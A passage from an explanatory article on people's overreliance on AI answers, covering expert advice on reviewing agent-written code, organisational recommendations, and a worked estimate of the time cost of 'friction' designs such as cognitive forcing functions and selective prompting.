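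Osmani also recommends reading the agent's code as if a junior colleague had written it, and asking the model to argue against its own answer, which resembles the two-sided explanations in the exam experiment. Osmani advises engineers to keep each change small, because a person can read 50 lines properly but not 600, to stop generating code when they are too tired to judge it, and to write some code without AI every week to check whether they still can.

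Perhaps the most useful suggestion is to treat no task as finished until there is evidence that the result works, such as a test that runs. A failed test exposes a mistake even if the engineer was ready to believe the agent. But tests can miss errors. One of Osmani's own examples of surrender is an engineer who sees that all the tests pass and approves a long change with a subtle error in the middle.

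Cornelia Walther's advice to organisations is broader. In an October 2025 article from Thomson Reuters, she recommends pairing "AI literacy" with "human literacy", setting clear boundaries for AI, and using what she calls the 4T approach, in which systems are tailored, trained, tested and targeted. Thomson Reuters Institute's *How can companies mitigate the negative impacts of employees' overreliance on AI* (2026), a podcast page, adds that she wants companies to govern AI for dignity and well-being as well as speed. These aims are reasonable, but an employee looking at a chatbot's answer would struggle to work out from them what to do next. Her most concrete suggestion, in *Reclaiming Cognitive Autonomy in the Age of AI*, is to try doing one task tomorrow without AI, to feel the difference.

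Nave said on the Knowledge at Wharton podcast that companies might one day consider a person's tendency to surrender before hiring them, since an employee who only passes on an AI's answers adds nothing. Employers would first need a reliable test of that tendency, which the Wharton experiments don't provide.

### What friction costs

The main objection to all of these designs is that they make AI less convenient, so a company that adopts them may lose users to one that doesn't. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that in earlier research, the designs that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. Sabouri's participants liked one style least largely because it took too long. *Who Does What?* mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians, who see so many warnings that they stop paying attention.

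Friction can also make people reject good advice. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a paper on when people check a chatbot's answers, points out that relying on AI too little can be as harmful as relying on it too much. Written reasons avoided this problem in the student experiment. But Palod and colleagues cite a study in which several other interventions reduced overreliance without improving people's ability to tell when to rely on the AI.

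The student experiment gives a rough price for friction. Among students who didn't accept everything, the typical time for all eight decisions rose from about 120 seconds to 297, or 22 extra seconds per suggestion. Acceptance of flawed suggestions fell by 24 percentage points. The extra time needed to keep out one flawed suggestion is therefore about

22 seconds / (0.24 × share of suggestions that are flawed).

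When half the suggestions are flawed, as they were in the experiment, this comes to only three minutes. It rises to half an hour if one in twenty is flawed, and to two and a half hours if one in a hundred is. Even these figures assume that people stay equally alert as errors become rarer, which they probably don't.

The usual reply is to add friction only when an answer is uncertain or important. Xu and colleagues propose that disagreeing AI agents should force users to weigh both sides, but they accept that low-stakes searches should stay easy. They haven't tested their proposal on users. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises another proposal, FASCAI, which sets rules for when the AI should step in. When the AI is unsure and the person has the better record, the person decides alone. When the AI is very confident and has the better record, it can decide without asking. In between,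 it nudges the person towards faster or slower thinking. Holstein and colleagues' experiment with distorted images offers some support for being selective, since a bonus for independent work helped when it applied only to images where the AI was unsure.

Selective friction works only as well as the system can predict its own mistakes. If one suggestion in twenty is flawed, and the system prompts the user on a tenth of all suggestions and catches half of the flawed ones among them, then a quarter of the prompted suggestions are flawed. The time needed to keep out one flawed suggestion falls from half an hour to about six minutes. But the other half of the flawed suggestions reach the user without a prompt, and a user accustomed to prompts may assume that an answer without one is safe.
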